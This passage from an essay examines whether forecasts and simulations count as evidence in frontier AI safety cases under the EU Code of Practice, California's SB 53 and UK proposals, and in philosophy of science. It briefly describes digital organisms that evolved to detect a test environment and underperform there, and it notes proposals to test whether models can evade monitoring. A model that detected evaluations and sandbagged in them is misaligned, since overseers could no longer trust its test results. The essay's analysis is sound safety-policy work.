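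The label matters because the company must take the information into account when it models the risk (Measure 3.3) and when it estimates the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4). A forecast of algorithmic efficiency could therefore become an input to a risk model, whose output is then used in the decision to release. Because each projection model's output becomes an input to the next, a regulator who wanted to count only inputs as evidence would have to trace them back to the original measurements.

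Simulations raise a similar difficulty. Measure 3.2 lists them among the ways to evaluate an AI model, along with benchmarks and red-teaming. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, uses "simulating" to describe uplift trials, in which novices carry out safe versions of the main steps of, for example, a biological attack. A company could put a computer simulation of misuse in the same category.

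A company may estimate probability and severity in numbers, as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or it may rate the risk "moderate". Goemans and colleagues would probably approve of this flexibility, given their doubts about numerical thresholds. But a company that gives percentages builds up a record that reviewers can eventually check, while they can backtest a "moderate" rating only if the company has said what would count as a wrong rating.

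Measure 4.1 then requires an appropriate safety margin but gives no formula for its size. In setting the margin, the company must consider possible capability gains after the assessment, weak elicitation in its tests, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", and the chance that someone gets around its safeguards. With a threshold of 50%, a company that assumed the slowest rate of improvement could defend a margin of 17 percentage points. Its limit would be 33%, so it could release the AI model that scores 30%. A company that assumed the fastest rate would have to set its limit at 23%, and would need to hold the same AI model back or add safeguards.

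The strongest demand on projections in these measures is that companies take historical accuracy into account. If a company forecast last year that an AI model would reach 40% by now, and it has reached 48%, then under Measure 4.1 the company should consider that eight-point miss when it sets the next margin. But one miss is weak evidence of how large the next will be, and companies that have been making such forecasts for only a year or two have few results to draw on.

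Under the Code, companies may release an AI model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If they can reasonably foresee the risks soon becoming unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires them to act before going ahead, for example by restricting access or adding safeguards. A projection of unacceptable risk can therefore oblige a company to act even when current test results are satisfactory. Recital (g), one of the introductory statements that guide the Code's interpretation, also invokes the precautionary principle and calls for signatories to extrapolate current trends in adoption and research when they identify systemic risks.

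The recital is about finding risks, and does not suggest that a company could use a reassuring extrapolation to dismiss one. This fits the argument that alarming projections should need less support than reassuring ones. But reassuring projections still affect the release decision, because a company that sets its margin at 17 points is relying on a forecast that its AI model will improve by less than that.

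The company must give the AI Office a detailed justification for release, including its safety margins. Under Measure 7.2, it must also describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail. For a case built on the fastest rate, an obvious condition would be better tools adding more than 1.2 to the log-odds in a year. If a listed condition occurs, the company must update its report.

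The developer must also send the AI Office an update at least every six months for its most capable AI models, unless nothing relevant has changed or it is about to release a better one. After six months, the AI model that began at 30% should score about 38% at the slow rate and 44% at the fast one, so the AI Office would see a new measurement before either projection reached 50%. Frequent updates shorten the time anyone has to depend on the original forecast, though they don't make it more accurate.

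### How much the regulator gets to see

The Code is far more specific about tests than about projections. For each relevant test, the company must describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The company must also describe the results of its risk modelling and justify its risk estimates. Measure 7.3 does not list the data points behind a trend line, the code that fitted it or the curves the company rejected, though the AI Office could argue that a general duty to supply relevant information covers them.

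Some other requirements would help a regulator judge whether a trend is likely to continue. Companies must outline the techniques they plan to use over the next six months and how more advanced AI models may differ from current ones. They must also report material changes in the wider risk landscape, such as scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve capabilities (Measure 7.5). METR had to assume that OpenAI would not make an exceptional breakthrough during its six-month period. With this information, the AI Office could test such an assumption against the company's plans.

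If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late. It must meanwhile provide an interim report that gives its reasons for releasing the model and describes any changes in the risk landscape. During that time, the AI Office could have the company's conclusion and safety margin but not the documented test results behind its projections.

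The Code's first objective states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed only that the Code is an adequate voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. Signing has advantages, since the Commission has said that for signatories it will focus on monitoring whether they keep to the Code. But a company could file a timeline in the right form, with every assumption stated, and still fail to meet its legal duty to assess the risk if the assumptions were poor.

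The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists the Office's main powers, which are to demand information and documents, obtain access to AI models for its own evaluations, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, and people who work with AI companies can securely report suspected violations to the Office.

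The AI Office could use these powers to run its own tests and confirm that an AI model scores 30%. It could also demand documents to find out whether the company had considered a faster rate in its projection. Neither step would show which rate is right. For that, the AI Office would need its own forecasters or would have to wait for the next measurement.

Even the starting score can depend on a judgement that looks technical. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. When the AI model refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the cautious assumption that the AI model could have done the task. Suppose an AI model completes 30 tasks out of 100 and refuses ten. Its score is 30% if testers count refusals as failures and 40% if they count them as successes. If better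 tools then add 0.7 to the log-odds over a year, the projected scores are 46% and 57%.

Martino Lena considers OpenAI's choice defensible but objects that the company was not required to present it as a choice. The Code requires companies to justify some of their criteria but leaves them room to decide what an adequate justification is. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where companies make such judgements, so that it can compare their answers. The choice of curve in a projection would belong on it. Regulators could then see, for instance, whether companies tend to pick the curve that keeps their AI models below a threshold.

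A joint taskforce of the AI Office and the signatories discusses how to apply the Code. At its July 2026 meeting, according to the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office explained how companies can use post-release usage data in their risk assessments. Such data could replace some guesses in a risk model, such as how often users attempt misuse. The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company may consider going further because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

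The AI Office could also set clearer standards for projections. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the office will review the Code at least every two years and may issue guidance on the Code's concepts in the meantime. The office could use a review or guidance to explain what a company must show about a forecasting method, or how a poor forecasting record should affect the safety margin.

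### California, New York and the United Kingdom

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), by contrast, aims to produce more evidence for later policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the problem that the law is meant to ease. Governments may lock in bad policies if they act before they understand the risks, but the harm may come first if they wait. Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims.

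Under this approach, a company largely decides how much to rely on projections. If it used a trend line to justify its safeguards, it would presumably have to disclose the trend line as part of the evidence behind them. This is weaker than the EU Code, which calls for a timeline from every signatory, including those that would not otherwise have made one. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in company frameworks among the choices California makes in implementing the law. At that stage, California could require companies to state the assumptions behind their forecasts.

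New York, with its RAISE Act, and Illinois have followed California's model. If states ask for different levels of detail, the same company might publish only a projection in one state and a full account of its method in another. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to prepare for fully automated AI research, which would make trend lines even less reliable.

The United Kingdom has no comparable law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published in November, lists safety evidence before release as one of ten gaps in the country's safeguards. Developers of high-risk AI systems don't have to produce a safety assessment before deployment or submit one to independent scrutiny, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Developers told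 the committee that they would not release an unsafe model, but they use different thresholds, and each judges whether it has met its own.

The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the government's AI Security Institute. The regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a release. Developers would have to substantiate their claims, and a material change in an AI system's capabilities would trigger a new assessment. If someone kept measuring those capabilities, this trigger would limit how long anyone had to rely on an old forecast.

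Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. The need for projections would depend on the kind of limit ministers set. If they set a yearly probability of disaster, such as the one-in-ten-million objective in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, developers could show only by calculation that they met it. If they set a level of capability, developers could rely on tests for today's AI model and would need a projection only for the months ahead. The committee also thinks that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know what evidence officials used to set the limits and how to challenge those limits.

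### Thresholds and early warnings in company frameworks

The Frontier Model Forum describes company safety frameworks as guidelines for anticipating and managing new risks. In these frameworks, companies name dangerous capabilities in advance, say how and when they will test for them, and explain how the results will affect development and release. Naming a capability in advance lets a company forecast when it will need stronger safeguards. It can also lead to a dispute if outsiders think an AI model already has that capability.

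In November 2026, Anthropic faced a dispute over whether it had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. After METR published its study of Anthropic's research, Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a separate report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

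A single test cannot show that progress has accelerated. An analyst has to fit a trend to earlier progress, extend it, and compare the result with what happened, so a projection is part of the measurement. The answer also depends on which AI models the analyst can see. According to Mowshowitz, an estimate of about 1.7 times the earlier pace rose to about 1.9 once the calculation included recent internal models. A regulator with access only to public models might have concluded that progress was continuing at its old rate. If a framework set its threshold at a doubling of the pace, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would allow honest readers to disagree about whether the company had crossed it.

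The underlying scores come from a statistical model as well. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that Anthropic used the method in its policy evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview. Analysts assume that an AI model's chance of passing a task depends on its ability and the task's difficulty, and they estimate both from results on many benchmarks. They can then place AI models on one scale even if those models took different tests, and can follow progress after a model has mastered the older benchmarks. A reviewer who wants to examine the inputs to an acceleration estimate therefore has to go back to the separate benchmark results.

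OpenAI has proposed using a simpler quantity, pretraining loss, as an early warning. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which an AI model learns to predict text, and the loss measures its errors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that companies agree on "common limits" based partly on this loss. A company would not go past a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would work like capability thresholds, except that the company would measure the loss before turning the model into a finished product.

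Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. Kaplan agreed that companies can use loss to forecast how strong an AI model will be after pretraining, but saw drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which AI models learn to write code and solve problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives the figures for OpenAI's AI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index:

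| AI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of this effect, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. In these cases, loss stopped predicting capability when companies began to use more reinforcement learning.

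Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) take a more favourable view in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They conclude that a simple limit on perplexity, another way of expressing loss, would be good but less good than other proposals. They think companies could game it, but less easily than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it is a concrete number. This is a fair point against safety cases, which give a company more freedom to choose its argument. But even a number that is hard to dispute is of limited use to a regulator if it no longer tracks the capability that matters.

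IT之家 reports that Kaplan would prefer a combination of measures, including capability scores taken after all training, direct tests of whether an AI model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors inside the company. Kaplan would also have companies wait before using a new model to develop its successor. The wait would work somewhat like a safety margin measured in time instead of test points, giving people a chance to find an error in the forecast before the model affects its successor.

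Companies are also considering earlier assessments, which would make them rely more on forecasts. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a US federal law under which companies would assess risks before each training run and before internal use, as well as before release. Before training, there is no model to test, so the company has to work from earlier models, scaling laws and its own plans. A rule that accepted only tests of the model in question would leave that assessment without any evidence.

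### When a projection in a filing turns out wrong

Suppose a company tells the AI Office that its AI model will stay below a threshold for a year, but the model crosses the threshold after eight months. Under the Code, the company must update its report because the model's capabilities have changed materially. The measures don't settle whether the original release was justified, a question the sketch by Buhl and colleagues also leaves open. If the company had listed faster improvement as a condition that would end its justification, it could call the forecast an assumption, even if it had also used the forecast to argue that the risk was acceptable.

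Recital (d) would help the company, since it states that the AI Office will treat information about future developments as "subject to change". That is sensible for business plans, which companies revise for good reasons. It is less suitable for a forecast that a safety claim depends on, because a company could describe the same figure as firm support before release and as provisional afterwards. The Code requires the company to justify its timelines and to consider past accuracy when it sets a margin, but its measures set no minimum accuracy for a forecasting method.

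The same uncertainty would arise in California and under the British committee's plan. A company could offer a trend line as part of the evidence behind its practices, or to substantiate a safety claim, and a regulator would then have to decide how much the trend line proved.

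## The view that model outputs are evidence

On this view, anything is evidence if learning it should change a reviewer's confidence in a safety claim, even if it doesn't prove the claim. A forecast that an AI model will score 46% in a year is evidence if it should make a reviewer more confident that the model will stay below a 50% threshold. How much more confident the reviewer should be depends on how well someone has checked the projection model behind the forecast.

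The fullest defence of this view comes from the philosophy of science. In *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, Parker (2020) argues that the results of a reliable simulation can be evidence about the real world on two very different accounts of evidence. On the Bayesian account, a fact is evidence for someone if learning it justifies them in raising the probability of a hypothesis, given what they already know. On the stricter account, the fact must be likely if the hypothesis is true and unlikely if it is false, regardless of what anyone believes. Parker doesn't claim that either account is the best one.

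Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI model will stay below the threshold, which is odds of 3 to 2. In the past, the developer's method predicted "below" for 90% of the AI models that stayed below and for 30% of those that crossed. A prediction of "below" is therefore three times as likely for a model that will stay below as for one that will cross. After that prediction, by Bayes' theorem, the reviewer should multiply the odds by three, which gives 9 to 2, or about 82%. The table compares this method with two worse ones.

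| Predicts "below" when the AI model stays below | Predicts "below" when it crosses | Reviewer's confidence after a prediction of "below" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 30% of the time | 82% |
| 80% of the time | 70% of the time | 63% |
| Always | Always | 60% |

The method in the last row produces no evidence, however careful its arithmetic. The method in the middle row produces weak evidence, and Parker thinks that, on the Bayesian account, many of today's simulations produce evidence at least that strong.

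A projection model can be reliable for one task but not another. Parker describes a weather system that predicts the next day's high temperature at Heathrow well for a year, but does much worse across all major European airports over five years. Similarly, a developer might show that its method predicts the effect of new scaffolding over three months without showing that it works for new AI models over a year. Reviewers also have some choice about which past forecasts to compare a new one with. A method could have a good record on hacking scores in general but a poor one in periods when progress was speeding up.

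Lee and colleagues apply a version of this view to AI. Their catalogue puts risk calculations in one family of evidence and forecasting in another, alongside expert judgement. For expert judgement, they ask for diverse expertise, transparent reasoning and explicitly stated uncertainty. A trend line could belong to either family, since it takes judgement to choose and calculation to extend. It would make sense for a developer to meet the quality tests for both.

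### Claims about the future

The simplest argument for counting model outputs as evidence is that a safety case covers future use, which nobody can observe in advance. Buhl and colleagues give two years as an example of how long a safety case might hold, and METR had to look six months ahead in its assessment of OpenAI. If only observations counted, developers could offer no direct evidence about the period their safety case covers.

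This argument shows that developers need projections, but not that the projections are any good. If a weak forecast is the only support for a two-year claim, a regulator can tell the developer to make a three-month claim and test again. Projections also tend to be most needed where they are hardest to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026) notes that scientists mostly run simulations where data are sparse, which leaves little to compare the results against.

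Defenders can answer that tests have the same problem on a smaller scale. A developer who finishes testing an AI model on Monday and releases it on Tuesday assumes that Tuesday's users will behave like Monday's testers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that generalising from test results cannot guarantee future behaviour. A regulator who rejected every inference about the future would have to reject tests too, so the regulator needs a better reason to exclude forecasts. One such reason is the length of the forecast, because more can change in two years than in a day.

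### Measurements that depend on fitted curves

A time horizon comes from a fitted curve. Two AI models with the same 50% time horizon can differ greatly in the length of tasks they complete reliably if their curves have different slopes. Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours and each doubling of task length lowers its log-odds of success by 0.69. Its success rate will reach 80% on tasks a quarter as long, which take 3 hours. If each doubling lowers the log-odds by only 0.35, the 80% horizon is one-sixteenth of the 50% horizon, or 45 minutes.

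Analysts also have to choose which fitted quantity to follow. One participant in the discussion of the forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* describes the trend in the slopes as noisy and reports that it became statistically significant across companies only with Claude Opus 4.5. The participant prefers to extrapolate the horizon itself. Merged capability indexes are fitted quantities too. Defenders argue that if a regulator accepts these figures as evidence, it can't reject a projection merely because it comes from a fitted curve.

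Philosophers have had a similar debate about experiments. In *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, Parke (2014) argues that calling a study an experiment does not establish that it supports better conclusions than a simulation. One of Parke's examples is the twelve laboratory populations of the bacterium *E. coli* that Richard Lenski's group has kept evolving since 1988. Researchers used them to draw conclusions about mutation rates in wild *E. coli*, a very close relative, and to suggest an explanation for sudden bursts of change in the fossil record, which could involve almost any species. These two conclusions need separate justification, even though they come from the same experiment. Likewise, different conclusions drawn from the hacking puzzles in AI safety cases need separate justification.

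Parke's argument still favors tests over projections for AI, because Parke accepts that experiments usually have the advantage when people know little about what they are studying. Chemists understand bonds well enough to calculate how swapping an atom will change a molecule's shape, so an experiment would add little. But a simulation can't replace a trial of a new drug combination, because doctors don't understand the body well enough. AI is closer to the drug trial, since researchers have no settled theory of how capabilities grow. According to an abstract listed by PhilArchive, Sherrilyn Roush goes further and argues that experiments are superior to simulations, though not because they use the same material as the real thing.

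There is also a difference between fitting a curve within the range of the data and extending it beyond that range. In the earlier trend-line example, the AI model scored 15% a year ago and scores 30% now. Three curves pass exactly through both scores:

| Curve | Estimate for six months ago | Forecast for one year ahead | Forecast for two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 22.5% | 45% | 60% |
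| Straight line in log-odds | 21.6% | 51% | 72% |
| Doubling every year | 21.2% | 60% | 120%, which is impossible |

The curves differ by little more than one point halfway between the two tests, and by 15 points a year after the second. A time horizon of two hours, based on tasks that take from minutes to a day, is like the estimate for six months ago because both fall within the range of the data. If a reviewer doubts the two-hour figure, testers can check it now by adding more two-hour tasks, but they can't check next year's forecast until next year.

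Defenders of this view can fairly point out that some accepted measurements are also extrapolations, such as METR's very uncertain time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. That is a good reason to give such measurements less weight, but it doesn't make projections stronger evidence.

### Projection models as instruments

People trust thermometers without knowing the physics behind them because someone has checked their readings against known temperatures and found how far off they tend to be. Parker compares simulations to thermometers. If a simulation reliably comes within a stated margin of the truth, its result can be evidence that the real value lies within that margin of it. A projection model with a good backtest record would be a calibrated instrument in this sense. A reviewer could use the typical error that Jones and colleagues found in their backtest as the margin for their next forecast,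 provided the new queries came from the same source as the old ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stronger version of this idea from the philosopher Alvarado, who classes computer simulations as instruments, closer to microscopes and telescopes than to theories or experiments. People build instruments for a purpose, refine them over years and calibrate them, and an instrument can fail at its purpose. The encyclopedia adds that the view is recent and the debate over it is unfinished.

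The instrument view places heavy demands on developers. Alvarado and Symons argue that the sound mathematics or skilled experts behind a simulation do not justify trusting it. People trust someone's arithmetic because that person usually gets the right answer, not because arithmetic is reliable. By the same reasoning, a developer could not rely on the general success of scaling laws and would need to show that its own projection model had worked.

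Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough to trust a simulation if nobody understands how it works inside. Durán and Formanek think it can be, if it is supported by outside signs of reliability, such as established methods and competent experts. Symons and Horner object that software errors do not occur at random. A typical scientific program has more than 100 million possible paths, so a long run of good results may have missed the faulty ones. Alvarado adds that users of an instrument need to know how it fails. These objections are serious for a large simulation of misuse but matter much less for a trend line, because a reviewer can see every part of the line.

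The comparison with a thermometer has a more basic weakness. A thermometer touches the water, so hotter water produces a higher reading, but next year's AI model can't affect a forecast made today. If next year's tools are twice as good as expected, the forecast will still have been 46%.

People reasonably rely on weather forecasts, even though tomorrow's weather can't affect today's forecast. Today's atmosphere affects the forecast through observations and also produces tomorrow's weather, so the forecast can be a good indication of tomorrow's temperature. But this works only while the process that leads from today to tomorrow is stable and well understood. Meteorologists can use tested equations for that process and compare their forecasts with results every day. People who forecast AI progress have a few years of data and no such equations, and the process itself may be changing as companies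 use AI to speed up their own research. A forecasting record from before that change may not be a good guide afterward, just as a thermometer calibrated between 0 and 100 degrees may not be accurate at 500.

Parker concedes much of this, acknowledging that scientists often can't tell how accurate a simulation is, especially when it models conditions unlike any they have observed or systems that are complex and poorly understood. Both descriptions fit advanced AI.

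Defenders can still draw a more modest answer from Parker's account without comparing models to instruments. Parker classes simulation results as higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence exists. When a pathologist tells a patient that a tumour is benign, the patient learns that the medical evidence supports that diagnosis, without having seen the evidence or knowing how to interpret it. Similarly, a regulator that lacks the developer's data or expertise could learn from a projection what the existing data imply about next year, so it would not matter that the projection was made without contact with next year's AI model.

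If this answer is right, the value of a projection depends on what the regulator already knows. A regulator that has seen only the forecast of 45% learns something from it. A regulator that already has the scores of 15% and 30%, and has accepted the straight line, learns nothing more. It would be counting the same evidence twice if it treated the scores and the forecast as separate support. The pathologist's statement is valuable only because pathologists are usually right and have no stake in the result, which is not true of a developer that wants to release a product.

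Complex simulations can still be useful to people who have all the inputs. Parker describes an astrophysicist who wants to know whether an undiscovered planet could explain the orbits of icy bodies beyond Neptune. Equations she already accepts imply the answer, but she needs a computer to work it out. On Parker's account, the result is evidence for her even though her existing knowledge already implied it. A regulator who has all the inputs to a large simulation of misuse might be in the same position. Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, concludes that simulations are themselves arguments, which is closer to the view that only inputs are evidence.

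### Assumptions in the open

If a regulator refused to consider projections, its staff would still form expectations about next year, but informally. An expert who says that an AI model will "probably be fine for a year" may be assuming slow progress in tools without realising it. If a developer writes down a rise of 0.7 in log-odds per year, reviewers can ask why the figure isn't 1.2 and work out how much the forecast would change if it were. Buhl and colleagues make a similar argument for safety cases in general, which they think can reveal unstated assumptions in company safety frameworks.

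Explicit calculation can also contradict what the people who set it up expected. Parke describes researchers who tried to stop a population of self-copying computer programs from adapting. They ran a copy of each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that had improved. The population kept evolving anyway, because the programs had evolved a way to detect the test environment and perform worse there. The researchers did not foresee this result, even though they had written the rules. Someone who relies on informal judgement is less likely to be surprised in this way.

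Lee and colleagues want developers to state which kind of reasoning supports each claim, because no single kind is enough for AI. In the hacking example, deduction would cover the step from "the score stays below 50%" to "the AI model cannot carry out this attack", if the developer has justified the threshold. Statistical reasoning would give a range for next year's score. Lee and colleagues also include abduction, reasoning from an observation to its most plausible explanation. In their example, engineers whose AI system kept crashing considered memory leaks, corrupted data and overheating, and testing confirmed the leaks.

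Lee and colleagues use abduction to explain failures, but it could also help with forecasts. A developer could ask why the score rose from 15% to 30%. If one unusually good scaffold caused the whole rise, next year's gain could be much smaller, or much larger if another such scaffold appears. A steady trend is more believable if many small improvements caused the rise. That explanation would give a reviewer a reason to expect the line to continue, which the line alone can't provide. But Lee and colleagues warn that people can easily favour the explanation they already believe, so someone would need to test it.

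The argument from openness is weak in that an assumption can be visible and still be false. Lee and colleagues note that statistical reasoning is sensitive to the assumption of stationarity, that the process behind the data stays the same. A written projection helps a reviewer find that assumption, but the reviewer still won't know whether it will hold. Large simulations may not help even that much, since they can be too complex for anyone to inspect fully.

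A developer would expose the same assumptions whether the regulator called the output evidence or treated the projection as part of the argument and the 46% as its conclusion. Openness is therefore a good reason to require explicit projections, but it doesn't settle how a regulator should classify them.

### Being evidence and being sufficient evidence

Critics of projections often point out that trends can break, and defenders often reply that a trend is still informative. Both are right, because a trend line has some bearing on a safety claim but isn't enough to establish one.

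American courts treat the relevance of evidence separately from its sufficiency. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence* (2011), evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The official notes defend this low bar with the saying "A brick is not a wall". According to a court opinion quoted in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, judges should test whether the evidence is sufficient only once all of it has been presented.

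The notes in the U.S. Code add that relevance is a relation between an item and a particular claim, and that it can depend on some further fact. A spoken warning helps show that someone knew of a danger only if that person heard it. Similarly, a forecast could be excellent evidence about next year's hacking-test score but irrelevant to how many attacks to expect, if the tests don't predict real hacking skill.

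In the Bayesian example, the forecast raised the reviewer's confidence from 60% to 82%. If the regulator requires 99%, the forecast is evidence but is far from sufficient. Three more pieces of evidence of the same strength would bring the reviewer just past 99%, but only if they were independent. An expert panel that had studied the same trend line would add much less, because a break in the trend would probably make the panel wrong as well.

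Lee and colleagues leave out this distinction in one example. An organisation sets a risk limit of 0.25 for an AI system, estimates the system's risk score at 0.18, and accepts the system because 0.18 is lower. The example is only a sketch of statistical reasoning, but it gives no range for the estimate. If the plausible range were 0.10 to 0.30, the score would be evidence that the risk was below the limit, but not enough to establish it.

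How much evidence is enough also depends on the decision. Parker imagines a meteorologist who sees a forecast of 41°C in two days. Even if the forecast isn't enough for the meteorologist to know that the heat is coming, it may be enough to justify advising the city to warn the public, because a needless warning does far less harm than a missed heatwave. Similarly, a forecast that an AI model will reach 59% could justify extra safeguards, while an equally reliable forecast of 46% would not justify a release.

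A regulator might also have reason to exclude a forecast even if it accepts that the forecast is evidence. Under Rule 403, a judge can keep relevant evidence from a jury if the danger of misleading the jurors substantially outweighs the evidence's value. Expert reviewers, like jurors, can give a precise number more weight than it deserves. A regulator worried about this could refuse to consider forecasts from unchecked projection models, even if some of them would have had a little value as evidence.

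## The view that only the inputs are evidence

On this view, the test scores behind a trend line and a written record of an expert's opinion are both evidence, but the trend line itself is reasoning. A developer can still use the line in a safety case, but as part of the argument, where a reviewer should ask whether its premises are true and whether its conclusion follows from them.

Arnold (2011), in *Tools for Evaluating the Consequences of Prior Knowledge, but no Experiments*, defends the principle behind the view. Arnold places computer simulation on the theoretical side of science because a simulation can produce only results that its premises logically imply. On this account, new empirical data can come only from experiments, measurements and observations. Arnold warns that people who call simulations experiments may underestimate how much simulations need checking against the world.

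### Simulations as arguments

Beisbart defends two theses about how a simulation can be an argument. According to the reconstruction thesis, people can rewrite any simulation as an argument that justifies the same conclusion equally well. According to the practice thesis, running the simulation carries out that argument.

Beisbart's worked example is a pendulum that someone keeps pushing while friction slows it down. For some settings nobody can solve the equation of motion exactly, so a computer estimates the motion in short time steps. As an argument, the program has four premises:

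1. The pendulum starts at a certain angle.
2. It starts with a certain angular speed.
3. At each step, the new angle is the old angle plus the old speed times the length of the step.
4. At each step, the new speed is the old speed plus the acceleration times the length of the step, where the acceleration depends on gravity, friction and the push.

The conclusion gives the angle and speed at every later step. Because computers round numbers, Beisbart describes these values in the conclusion as approximately right.

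On this view, the result of a simulation is a conditional statement that the conclusion holds if the premises do. Scientists often leave out the "if" when nobody disputes the premises, for instance when they announce that a planet will capture an asteroid. A developer who reports only a projected test score also leaves it out, but with less justification, because one of the premises is open to dispute. A trend line depends on the past scores and on the claim that scores will keep rising in the same way. Test records can establish the past scores, but the developer has to argue that the trend will continue.

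The practice thesis needs a more controversial assumption. Computers don't consciously reason, so Beisbart relies on the philosophers Clark and Chalmers's hypothesis that a person and a tool, such as a pocket calculator, can form a single thinking system. A regulator can probably ignore this part of the theory, because a projection can be reviewed as reasoning as long as somebody can write the argument out.

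Many simulations have premises that everyone knows to be false. Programs that simulate fluids, for example, often include an "eddy viscosity" that nobody thinks exists. One of Beisbart's solutions is to reword the premise to say that the fluid behaves *as if* it had this property. The same rewording suits AI projections, since no known law makes test scores follow a straight line or any other simple curve. The developer's premise would be that scores will behave as if they followed the curve, closely enough and for long enough to support the safety claim. This is easier to believe than the claim that scores obey a law, but the developer still has to give a reason to believe it.

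Beisbart's account covers only single runs of deterministic simulations, which always give the same output for the same input. *Why Monte Carlo Simulations are Inferences and not Experiments* (Beisbart and Norton, 2012) extends it to simulations that use random numbers and concludes that the randomness adds no new source of knowledge. A developer might simulate a month of attempted misuse 10,000 times and find that an attack succeeds in 2% of runs, give or take 0.3 percentage points. A million runs would shrink that margin to 0.03 points. But if real monitors miss five times as many attempts as the developer assumed, the estimate will be wrong, and more runs won't correct it.

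The account also leaves out validation, which means showing that a simulation represents its target well enough. Beisbart acknowledges this and thinks people could mostly write validation out as further arguments. Grünke's dissertation, *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science* (2022), has a chapter on Beisbart co-written with Schweer. Grünke accepts that simulations can be rewritten as arguments but doubts that this explains how people learn from them. Scientists usually infer a general pattern by comparing many runs, an inductive step that no single run contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a broader sense of "simulation" that includes choosing the model and justifying the inferences from it.

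This is a serious gap in a theory of scientific knowledge but a smaller one in a rule for safety cases, because a developer who uses a projection in its argument already has to support the premise that the curve will hold, as it would any other claim. Beisbart's theory shows where that support is needed, but not what would be good enough.

### Measurements that are also inferences

Lusk (2016), in *Computer simulation and the features of novel empirical data*, challenges the distinction between data and inference. People work out a tree's age by counting its rings, and a mercury thermometer gives a temperature only because its makers knew how temperature relates to the height of the column. In both cases, people measure one quantity and infer another. Lusk argues that if these results count as empirical, some simulation results should too, provided that the assumptions behind the inference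 accurately represent the situation.

Under Arnold's useful test, a method that combines measurement with heavy computation is still empirical if its result concerns the same system that supplied the data. By this test, METR's time horizon for an AI model it has tested is a measurement, even though it comes from a fitted curve, but a projected horizon for next year's AI model is not. The test is harder to apply to a released AI model with next year's scaffolding. The AI model is the same, but the system an attacker would use includes the scaffolding, so it seems better to treat the result as a projection.

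Lusk's condition leads to a similar conclusion. Foresters know that most trees add one ring a year and can check this on trees of known age. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how much new tools will add to an AI model's abilities.

### What an output adds to its inputs

The inputs-only view also has a precise form in probability theory. Let H be a safety claim, such as that an AI model will stay below a capability threshold for a year. Let D be the data, M a full description of the projection model's structure, and O its output. For a reviewer who knows D and M and can do the calculation,

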